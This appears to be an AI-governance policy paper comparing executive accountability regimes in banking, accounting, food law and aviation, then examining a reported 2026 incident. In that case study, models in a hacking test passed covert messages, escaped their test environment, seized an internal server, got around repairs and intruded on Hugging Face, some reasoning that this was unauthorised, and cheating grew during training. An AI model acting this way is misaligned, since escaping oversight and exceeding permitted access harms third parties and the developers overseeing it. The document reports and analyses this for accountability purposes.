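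Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judged the regime sound in principle but disappointing in practice. A later study that Hickman co-wrote, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concluded that the shortage of fines seemed to matter little, except for the signal it sends. Hickman (2024), summarising that work, still credits the regime with making senior managers take more responsibility. If that is right, most of the benefit comes from telling people clearly what their job is and having a supervisor ask about it. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, and supervisors increasingly ask firms in letters to name the manager who will fix a problem.

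Australia gave bank executives similar duties in 2018, and the evidence there agrees. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable and that this encouraged more careful, deliberate thinking. They also spoke to the executives' subordinates, which makes the findings more credible. But Mallesons' *Bank risk culture* describes a regulator's survey in which Australian bank executives and ordinary staff had different views of how well their banks handled risk, so executives' own accounts may be too favourable.

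None of these studies shows that banks lost less money or failed less often. The best evidence on those outcomes comes from a much earlier period. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when managers could lose their personal wealth if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected property that wives brought to a marriage, but only for couples who married after the change. As a result, two otherwise similar bankers could have very different amounts at stake depending on when they married. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that began in 1873.

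This study is good evidence that personal exposure can reduce actual risk, but those bankers lost money automatically when their banks did. A modern executive faces a small chance of a fine several years later, and insurance or an indemnity often covers at least part of the cost.

### Britain keeps the names and cuts the paperwork

In July 2025 the British government set out to halve the regime's burden on firms. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) followed in April 2026, after 58 responses, many from the industry. The first rule changes took effect that month. Parliament is considering the larger changes in a bill that reached the House of Commons in September, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

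The main proposed cut is to certification. Firms currently have to confirm every year that each certified employee is fit for the job, and many told the government that the certificate had become a formality. In October the two regulators proposed ending this requirement for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of their costs under the regime. The regulators hope to finish the rules in the first half of 2027.

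Senior managers would keep their duty of responsibility, but firms could fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of asking for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* think this could let unsuitable people into these posts, and the FCA accepts that less oversight could raise risk. The government also wants to move the detailed requirements for Statements of Responsibilities from statute to the regulators' rulebooks.

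The reforms are partly meant to promote economic growth, so they are imperfect evidence of what worked. Still, they suggest that anyone copying the regime should start with a few of the most senior people. An annual certificate for every engineer who works on a model would be expensive, and Britain's decade of experience suggests it would add little.

### American executives who sign the accounts

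In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must sign each quarterly and annual report. Congress introduced this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. By signing, the executives certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

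California's first AI safety bill would have required a similar signature, and studies of how investors respond to such signatures have had mixed results. In the summer of 2002, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of nearly 1,000 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movement in share prices, whether or not a company's executives had certified. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that shares rose at the 42 banking groups it examined. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to read, so a signature may be more useful where outsiders can see less. That would be encouraging for AI, but 42 companies in one summer are a small sample, and share prices reflect what investors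 believe rather than whether executives became more honest.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) covers two ways that companies inflated their reported profits between 1987 and 2005. They could manipulate accounting estimates, or they could change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulating estimates became steadily more common until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and then declined, while changing the business became more common after the Act. The Act changed many things at once, including the supervision of auditors, so these shifts can't be attributed entirely to the requirement that executives certify financial reports. But executives seem to have moved from manipulation that the law made dangerous to manipulation that was harder to punish and possibly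 worse for the company.

Requiring an executive to certify safety test results could have the same effect, because the easiest way for executives to protect themselves is to run fewer tests that might fail.

The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and the prosecution used their testimony against Scrushy. A jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge in 2005. The Act punishes only knowing falsehood, and Scrushy's defence was that the subordinates had hidden the fraud. (A judge in a shareholders' suit later ordered Scrushy to pay about $2.9 billion.)

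### Food, drugs and the power to prevent harm

American food and drug law removes that defence. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors found rats and mice in one warehouse in 1970 and in another in 1971, and wrote to Park about the second. They still found signs of rodents when they returned in March 1972. Park said that the company had capable people dealing with the problem. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

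Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and did not, but they don't have to prove that the executive knew about it or took part in it. The executive can argue in defence that prevention was impossible, but not that it was somebody else's job. Acme's offence was keeping food where it could become contaminated, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone fell ill.

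Later penalties were harsher. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a salmonella outbreak with nearly 2,000 confirmed cases, to three months in prison each. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and an appeals court upheld the sentences.

Prosecutors use the doctrine so seldom that there is little evidence on whether it makes food or medicine safer, and the evidence available is discouraging. In 2007 three top executives of the company behind the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty to misleading labelling and paid $34.5 million between them. Its sister company, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to further crimes in 2020. Prosecutors never charged the family that owned both. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a review of 58 studies of corporate crime, is the closest to a broad test.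 It found, as Braithwaite did, that punishment alone had little consistent effect. Regular inspections combined with other measures did better, but the review covers many kinds of offence and few of its studies concern this doctrine.

### The airline executive who controls the money

Aviation rules place responsibility for safety on the person who controls the budget. Under European rules, an airline must appoint an accountable manager, usually the chief executive, with the authority to make sure everything safety requires is paid for. American rules are more explicit, requiring that the "accountable executive" control the money and the staff and have final authority over operations. A separate safety manager monitors hazards and reports to the accountable manager.

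An accountable manager therefore has the resources to meet the responsibility, which a compliance officer often lacks. Thompson would object that the person responsible for safety is also responsible for profit. Airlines address this conflict partly by having a separate safety manager and partly through a regulator that can ground them.

Flying has become much safer, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody has isolated the accountable manager's contribution. The post is one part of a wider safety management system. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in 2012, found only 37 directly relevant articles among about 2,000. Well-run systems were associated with better safety, and managers' commitment seemed to be one of the most important factors, but this may simply be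 because companies that are good at safety are also good at running such systems.

Courts have treated airline executives inconsistently. After a Helios Airways jet crashed near Athens in 2005, killing all 121 people on board, a court in Cyprus acquitted the airline's chief executive, but a Greek court convicted him of manslaughter four months later. American rules also left out aircraft manufacturers, such as Boeing, until 2024, although they already required airlines to name a responsible manager.

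### What would carry over to AI

The small number of frontier developers makes supervision much easier. About a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026, while the PRA alone supervises roughly 1,500 firms. A regulator with a few dozen experts could know every senior manager in the industry personally. But "reasonable steps" usually means what a competent person in the same job would do, and very few people hold that job. If they all skip an expensive test, skipping it starts to look reasonable. Courts can still find a common practice unreasonable. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for having no working radios, even though most tugs had none.

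Immature standards are a bigger obstacle. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required figure, and an inspector who finds rats knows there is a violation, but nobody outside an AI company has decided whether a hacking filter may miss 1% of disguised requests or 5%. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in AI applications, notes that an international standard for managing AI has existed since 2023, but there is little evidence of how well such arrangements work. It adds that a governance committee can meet without any record that it has ever changed a deployment decision.

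A regulator could begin with the simpler question of whether the company's controls work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a penalty that an Australian court imposed on FIIG Securities, an investment firm that had a plan for responding to security incidents but had never tested it. A regulator could ask an AI developer when it last practised shutting down a model, without waiting for the science of AI safety to mature.

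The most serious problem is that AI developers have no equivalent supervisor. British senior managers take their statements of responsibilities seriously largely because someone from the Prudential Regulation Authority will read them and ask awkward questions. A British regulator must first prove that the firm broke a rule, and California's SB 53 already provides one by making it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework. But no state agency can then ask which manager was responsible and whether that person took reasonable steps. The European Commission can demand documents but can't approve or ban an executive. If nobody outside the company ever questioned a responsibilities map, it would be a formality.

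Harm, or at least catastrophic harm, is also less frequent in AI than in banking. Banks make enough small mistakes for firms and regulators to learn what careful management looks like, and nearly 400 bonus cuts in five years gave them some experience. An AI regulator would learn far too slowly if it waited for disasters, so it would have to treat late tests, failed filters and ignored warnings as breaches in themselves, as food law did with the conditions in Park's warehouse.

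Outside approval is more valuable when founders control the board. In Britain the chief executive and the chair need the regulators' approval too, whoever owns the shares. At Anthropic, where the founders can outvote the public, a regulator that could refuse or remove an executive would be an unusually independent check. Research on accounting fraud suggests why a named subordinate is not enough. *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2011) compared companies accused of manipulation with similar ones. The finance chiefs involved had no unusual financial incentive to cheat, but their chief executives were more powerful than most, and the evidence suggested that the finance chiefs had given in to pressure. An RSO at a founder-run company could easily face the same pressure.

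The Park doctrine also fits founders best, because someone with most of the shareholder votes can hardly claim to have been powerless.

Some smaller British rules for banks would be useful to AI developers straight away. A 12-week limit on stand-ins would be awkward for a company that often reorganises its safety leadership, as OpenAI does. Banks told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff. Banks must also obtain references covering six years of a senior candidate's conduct, which would matter in AI, where safety staff regularly move between rivals. The PRA found that some banks became nervous about hiring anyone whose references contained a single adverse comment, so a safety executive who had objected to a launch would need some protection from a retaliatory reference.

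### Proposals and objections

In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether banks that use AI should give one senior manager a prescribed responsibility for it. Most respondents said no, according to the regulators' 2023 summary, because AI is spread across a bank and the existing managers already answer for their own areas. This objection is fair for a bank but much weaker for a frontier developer, where the model is the core of the business and its release can be decided in one meeting.

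*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that frontier developers should have to meet broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, under close supervision. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before deploying it. The proposal does not involve named managers, but the two ideas complement each other because "reasonable steps" is itself a broad principle, and a knowledgeable supervisor has to work out what it requires. Both ideas are weak if the supervisor lacks that knowledge. A supervisor that can't judge a safety case will probably check whether the company has filled in every section. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022) warns of a similar problem in banking, where rigid enforcement could lead firms to treat good culture as a box-ticking exercise.

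*Law at the Speed of AI* concentrates on records. It describes an Australian case, *ASIC v Bekier*, in which a court found that two senior executives of the casino company Star Entertainment had breached their duty of care, partly by not telling the board about risks. The court dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors. Records of who warned whom, and when, are the evidence that separates the two groups, so good records may protect directors who received no warning as much as they expose executives who gave none. The paper also proposes automatically checking every action an AI agent takes against company policy, because people applying the policy themselves will often act too late. Such a check could stop an agent from breaking a written rule, but it couldn't show a court whether the executive who approved the rule had thought about it properly.

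Rosenbacke and colleagues want public bodies to keep a register of decisions for every programme that uses frontier AI, and to refuse to buy from suppliers that can't explain who has the power to stop a system. Buyers could demand this without waiting for a new regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. A senior managers regime could still apply to the executive who approved the publication, but neither the regime nor the executive could do anything about people who modified the model afterwards.

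## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

When a British bank fails its customers, regulators can ask which manager was responsible and whether that person took reasonable steps. Outsiders can ask the same questions about the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models left an internal test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has described the models' behaviour in great detail but has disclosed much less about the people who could have stopped them.

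### From the first signs to the shutdown

OpenAI gave most of the incident's dates in a technical report on August 26. On May 12, a model in training began leaving messages for other models on an internal system, although they were supposed to work separately. By May 26, some models had reached the internet without permission. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access, but training continued.

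On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security responders to suspicious activity. They traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on July 4 the models' activity knocked out an internal server. The next day responders took the server offline after finding that the models had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

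The models were back on the internet by July 8, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 20, after investigating another alert on its own network, OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

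OpenAI began stopping the tests as soon as it had investigated that last alert. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and on July 25 the company ended training of the main model involved. On July 29, nine weeks after the team first noticed something wrong, it found one more version still running.

| Date | Decision | Who made it, by OpenAI's account | What is unknown |
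|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Training continues despite unauthorised messages and internet access | Not stated; "an internal team" noticed the activity | Whether the team told anyone senior |
| June 27 | The hacking test continues after an alert | On-call staff advised that it need not stop | Whether a manager reviewed the advice |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume after repairs | Not stated | Who approved the restart, and who could have refused |
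| July 19–20 | OpenAI stops the tests | Not stated | Whether the responders needed anyone's permission |
| July 25 | OpenAI ends training of the main model | Not stated | Who ordered it, and why it took five days |

### Who had the duty to stop the test

It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI had a specific duty to stop a test that was going wrong. In August the company promised to define who can pause such work, who can approve a restart and who coordinates warnings to affected companies, which suggests that these responsibilities were not clear in June.

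OpenAI may not have broken any of its own written rules by testing this model with many of its usual protections switched off. Not For Private Gain points out that the *Preparedness Framework* applies to models in internal use, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers models released outside the company. But running a model in a test may not count as internal use. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not place any model at that level until September.

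The Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so it would have been natural to take the decision about restarting on July 7 to them. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone consulted the group. Safety leadership was also changing, so even a well-written duty might have had nobody settled in the post to carry it out. According to Not For Private Gain, the head of safety systems had announced their departure days before the attack, and the head of preparedness moved to a narrower job at about the same time.

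It is also not known whether the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of this before the intrusion. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a July 24 statement in which OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review, so the SSC was involved by then. OpenAI says in the technical report that its investigation and repairs had gone through its usual safety governance, but doesn't explain what the committee asked for or changed.

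OpenAI could publish the date on which the committee first learned that models had taken control of an internal server. If the committee was not told on July 5, it could not use its power to demand safeguards when they were most needed. If it was told, it has to explain why it let the tests resume two days later.

OpenAI's account contains one clear failure to pass information upward. According to the company, responders on June 27 linked the alert to models that were using an internal system as a message board, and another team had seen the messages in May. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the message board existed or understand how much the messages mattered, and the tests restarted without that information.

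A just culture would protect an on-call engineer who honestly misjudged an unfamiliar alert, but a manager who had never decided which alerts engineers must pass on would be harder to excuse.

### Two employees had warned executives

On September 29, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

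The employees' warning is the most damaging evidence against OpenAI's leadership, partly because it was so close to what went wrong. OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it later admitted they were not running on the tests that led to the attack. The employees had identified the gap that let the attack on Hugging Face go unnoticed, though as far as anyone knows they had not predicted the attack itself.

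The Times saw the messages, but they aren't public, and the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the workers. Executives at a large AI company presumably receive many warnings, some of which turn out to be wrong. Still, an executive who disagrees with a warning can give reasons. "We need to release on time" explains why monitoring was inconvenient, but doesn't address whether it was necessary.

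The Times did not name the executives who replied. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that, according to employees, Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, and Sam Altman, the CEO, was not closely involved. Under the British rules for banks, Altman could have delegated security to them but would still have had to supervise their work.

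An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it must improve faster. The two employees' warning had already reached the top of the company, so a better channel would not have helped them. They needed someone with a duty to answer it, just as the CEO in the earlier hospital example would have to reply in writing before launch.

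The executives' answer is also relevant to OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, under which directors may consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this commitment, citing incidents that include the attack. But the commitment applies to directors, and Altman is the only director who works for the company. If another executive decided that the release date mattered more than monitoring, the commitment may not have covered that decision.

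Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks management should be replaced and the board should be liable if it does nothing. Holding the board liable would be difficult under Delaware law because there is no public evidence that the emails reached the directors. Since the Times published its report, though, the directors can hardly claim not to know about the warnings, so their conduct after that point will be easier to judge.

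### Misaligned models or bad management?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident largely to misalignment, meaning that the company's models pursued aims their developers did not intend. It also admits to gaps in OpenAI's safeguards and weaknesses in how the company handled early warnings.

There is good evidence for misalignment. No person told the models to attack anyone. Some produced reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead, while others refused to take part. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the main model involved and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common over one training run. The test made this worse because some of its tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another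 during the attack.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject this description of the incident, arguing that talk of "rogue" agents hides ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held responsible. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

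Their best evidence is that people at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, let a test continue in June and restarted it in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes the technical report as an account of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

One of OpenAI's own results also supports their case. After the incident, the company measured how often its models tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of test. Using the instructions and software that normally come with ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100, so the behaviour depended heavily on a setup that people had chosen.

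OpenAI had a fair reason to test without the safeguards that make a model refuse, since they would have kept it from measuring the most the model could do. That reason doesn't explain why the monitors were missing too, because a monitor that only watches doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on training and on its staff's use of coding models, which is understandable, but this left out tests that encouraged powerful models to hack.

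Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI's staff made repairs they considered good enough, and the models got around those repairs within about a day. The article's timeline is also a little harsh, since it includes the fact that the models were still running until July 23 but omits that OpenAI had begun stopping the hacking tests days earlier.

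The two accounts are compatible, because misalignment explains why the models did something nobody asked for and management explains why they had nine weeks to do it. Management matters more for accountability, because only people can owe a duty. OpenAI's account may strengthen the case against its managers. If the bad behaviour had been building in training for weeks, the company had more chances to notice it, and by July 7 it already knew that its models had taken over one of its own servers.

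The best defence of the managers is that the risk is clearer in hindsight. Nobody had seen a group of AI agents attack another company before, so a responder in June might reasonably have expected the trouble to stay inside OpenAI. It would help to know how many similar alerts the responders received that month. The June 27 advice looks like an ordinary mistake if there were hundreds and nearly all were harmless, but much worse if there were three.

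### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

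But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it excludes the signs in May, the June 27 advice and the discussions that led to the restart. Nguyen and colleagues add that METR did not assess how well the safeguards had worked, how good OpenAI's investigation was or whether its planned fixes would work.

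The review therefore provides useful evidence about the models but almost none about management. This may be partly because METR's researchers are experts on how models behave. A company that wanted its executives' decisions examined would more naturally hire a law firm, as OpenAI did after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. OpenAI also retained outside lawyers for this incident, but it has not published any findings from them about who decided what.

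### Who bore the consequences

Hugging Face suffered the direct harm. OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and copied four private collections of code. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked them, among other things, to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences.

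The incident also hurt OpenAI somewhat, mainly by delaying its research. But there is no public sign that any executive lost a job, pay or authority because of it. The only people known to have lost their jobs afterwards were three safety staff, and OpenAI denies that their dismissal was related to the incident.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents both sides of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. When the dismissals became public on October 1, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

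Korbak said OpenAI stated verbally that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Wang said the stated reason was opening an executive's email. Wang also said that OpenAI had granted access to the email for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove the access. In *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026), Balesni and Korbak say they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

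On October 8 the three published a joint letter denying that they had leaked concerns that OpenAI's Astra model would be hard to monitor. They feared the company would use their dismissal to give outside auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied retaliating against them and said it had not abandoned its safety commitments.

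Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details publicly. But OpenAI's position would be more convincing if someone other than its management had reviewed the evidence. The SSC could have done this, since the case involved the staff who had worked with the outside investigators, but it isn't known whether the committee was consulted. Nor is it known whether any of the three had sent the earlier warnings, because the Times did not name those employees.

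Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", which is too strong for this evidence. Whoever is right, the remaining staff will probably be more careful about what they tell outside auditors.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, also resigned in October and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". That approach is reasonable for improving a chatbot, but in July another company bore some of the consequences of an error.

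### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Altman said on July 28 that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The pause covered one type of training on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. Not For Private Gain notes that the company restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after publishing its technical report.

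The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27 the test continued because nobody decided that it had to stop. Under the new rule, being unsure whether such an alarm is false is enough reason for an on-call engineer to interrupt an important project late at night.

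OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but it is an easy test of the monitors because the company already knew what to look for. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and the test continued even though the alarm worked on June 27.

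The plan for handling incidents is less finished. OpenAI says it will define which behaviour staff must report upward, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart, but the August plan doesn't name the offices. OpenAI also promises a route for reporting misbehaviour that employees notice themselves, which would cover the team in May. It is less clear whether this route would cover a general complaint about inadequate monitoring, like the one the two employees sent.

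Several later decisions suggest that OpenAI became more cautious. In August it said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the SSC. In November the company published safeguards for research and internal use as well as for releases.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI did much of this in the wrong order. The *Preparedness Framework* was supposed to set out safeguards for a Critical model before OpenAI had one, but the company classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and then worked out the protections as it went. The criticism is fair, because the main purpose of fixing duties in advance is to keep executives from having to design them while a product is waiting for release.

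### Anthropic and Meta

Models from developers other than OpenAI also got into other organisations' systems in 2026. Not For Private Gain says the incidents at Anthropic and Meta happened because the companies had accidentally left models in an environment without proper isolation. According to the summary of the Times report, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all disclosed cases in which their models attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge.

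An account of that kind at least identifies a human mistake, since somebody misconfigured the environment. OpenAI's account focuses more on the models, which got past isolation that was supposed to hold. The difference may simply reflect what happened. OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious of these, according to Not For Private Gain, and its models had to overcome much more.

Neither account of the Anthropic and Meta incidents names the person or office responsible for the mistake. This matters most at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a duty to oversee how the company carries out its safety policy. The public has not heard whether the RSO had to answer for the faulty setup. On July 28, Jared Kaplan, who became RSO in 2024, signed a letter with more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, asking the US government to support international work on ways to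 deliberately slow automated AI development. The request is sensible, but it concerns future government action and does not address any failure by a company's officer.

### Would a named officer have made a difference?

Suppose OpenAI had given one executive a written duty to approve any restart after a security incident. On July 7 that person would have had to sign, and would have had good reason to ask the responders what the models had been doing for the previous two months. Someone might then have mentioned the message board. The executive might have kept the tests on hold for another week while engineers searched for other weaknesses, and Hugging Face might never have been attacked.

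The officer might just as easily have signed, since the repairs looked adequate, a release was waiting and the executives had already decided that speed mattered more. The officer would probably have helped only if they had heard about the earlier signs and could resist the pressure. They would also have needed a deputy with the same authority, because several important dates fell on weekends. June 27 was a Saturday, and the July 5 incident began on the Sunday after Independence Day.

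One incident can't establish which version is more likely. It does show that having an advisory group, a board committee and two published frameworks doesn't ensure that a developer will reliably stop a dangerous test. It can't show how often such arrangements fail, because outsiders rarely learn about the tests that staff stopped in time. They might not have learned much about this test if Hugging Face had not noticed and disclosed the intrusion.

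Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain quotes an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If similar warnings preceded those incidents too, it would be much harder to blame the Hugging Face incident on an unlucky weekend. But almost nothing is public about who made the decisions in the other incidents.

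### The official investigations

Investigators with legal powers could find out more about the incident. Alabama's attorney general issued the first subpoena on August 24, according to Gold (2026) in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September, then issued a subpoena about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

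By early November, Nguyen and colleagues had also listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of Montana and Florida. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served a subpoena as well. None of these investigations seems to have produced public findings yet.

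California and Delaware are in the strongest position because OpenAI made its safety promises to them when it restructured. They can ask for the contract that defines the SSC's approval right and for whatever the committee received between May and July. They can also subpoena emails and chat messages, which shareholders mostly can't get under Delaware's amended law. They could therefore learn who answered the two employees, who approved the restart on July 7, and whether either decision came before the board.

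Most of these inquiries target the company, but Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of Altman as well. If the employees' description of OpenAI is accurate, Altman had left most daily security decisions to Brockman and Stuckey. An investigator would then have to ask what Altman did to check their work, and whether anyone had told them in writing that stopping a dangerous test was their job.

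## What repair would require of executives after a harmful decision

An attorney general who learns which executive restarted a dangerous test can sue the company or make it change its methods, but the people the decision harmed may never hear from that executive. Dekker's questions about who is hurt, what they need and who has to provide it would give the executive more to do. Dekker developed them for workplaces such as hospitals and airlines, where the person in trouble is usually a nurse or a mechanic, so they need some adapting for someone who runs the company.

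### Six steps

Frontier developers publish plans for investigating an incident, but none seems to have published one for repairing the harm. Dekker's questions lead to six steps for executives, with separate tasks for the CEO, the named safety executive and a director.

| Step | CEO | Named safety executive | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify everyone the decision hurt | Opens the records and pays for the search | Lists staff who raised concerns and what happened to them | Checks that management hasn't left people out |
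| Let them say what they need | Accepts a facilitator from outside the company | Answers technical questions | Hears the requests directly, not through management |
| Explain the choice to them in person | Explains why it went ahead | Explains what they warned of and what they did when overruled | Explains what the board knew and did |
| Agree compensation and changes | Commits the money | Advises which changes would work, and by when | Approves the terms |
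| Rewrite future duties | Accepts limits on their own discretion | Gets the power or information they lacked | Puts the new duties into the company's rules |
| Have an outsider check later | Gives access | Supplies the records | Makes sure the people harmed see the results |

Executives have to hear from the people who were harmed before choosing a remedy, because a company that chooses first will tend to offer what it was going to do anyway. They also have to hear from staff who raised concerns. A tester whom a manager sidelined for being right was harmed too, and colleagues will notice how the company treats that person.

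The explanation is the hardest step. It covers what the executive knew, what else they could have done and why they didn't do it, and the listener can check much of this against documents. An apology is different, since an executive can be sincerely sorry about an outcome without revealing anything about the choice that led to it. A lawyer or a head of communications can't give the explanation because they would only be reporting someone else's reasons.

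Executives would have to accept these obligations in their contracts before anything goes wrong, because after a disaster lawyers will advise them to keep quiet.

### A release over a written reservation

In an invented case, a developer plans to release a health assistant on March 2. Its framework allows the model to encourage a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine in at most 0.5% of the relevant test conversations, but the model does so in 4%. A week before the release, the safety officer, who can advise but not veto, writes to the CEO recommending a six-week delay. The CEO releases the model on time because a $40 million contract with a pharmacy chain depends on the date. The board's safety committee receives a copy of the officer's memo deep in a pack of papers, and nobody mentions it. By May, 14 users with epilepsy have gone to hospital after stopping their medicine, and another,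 aged 22, has died.

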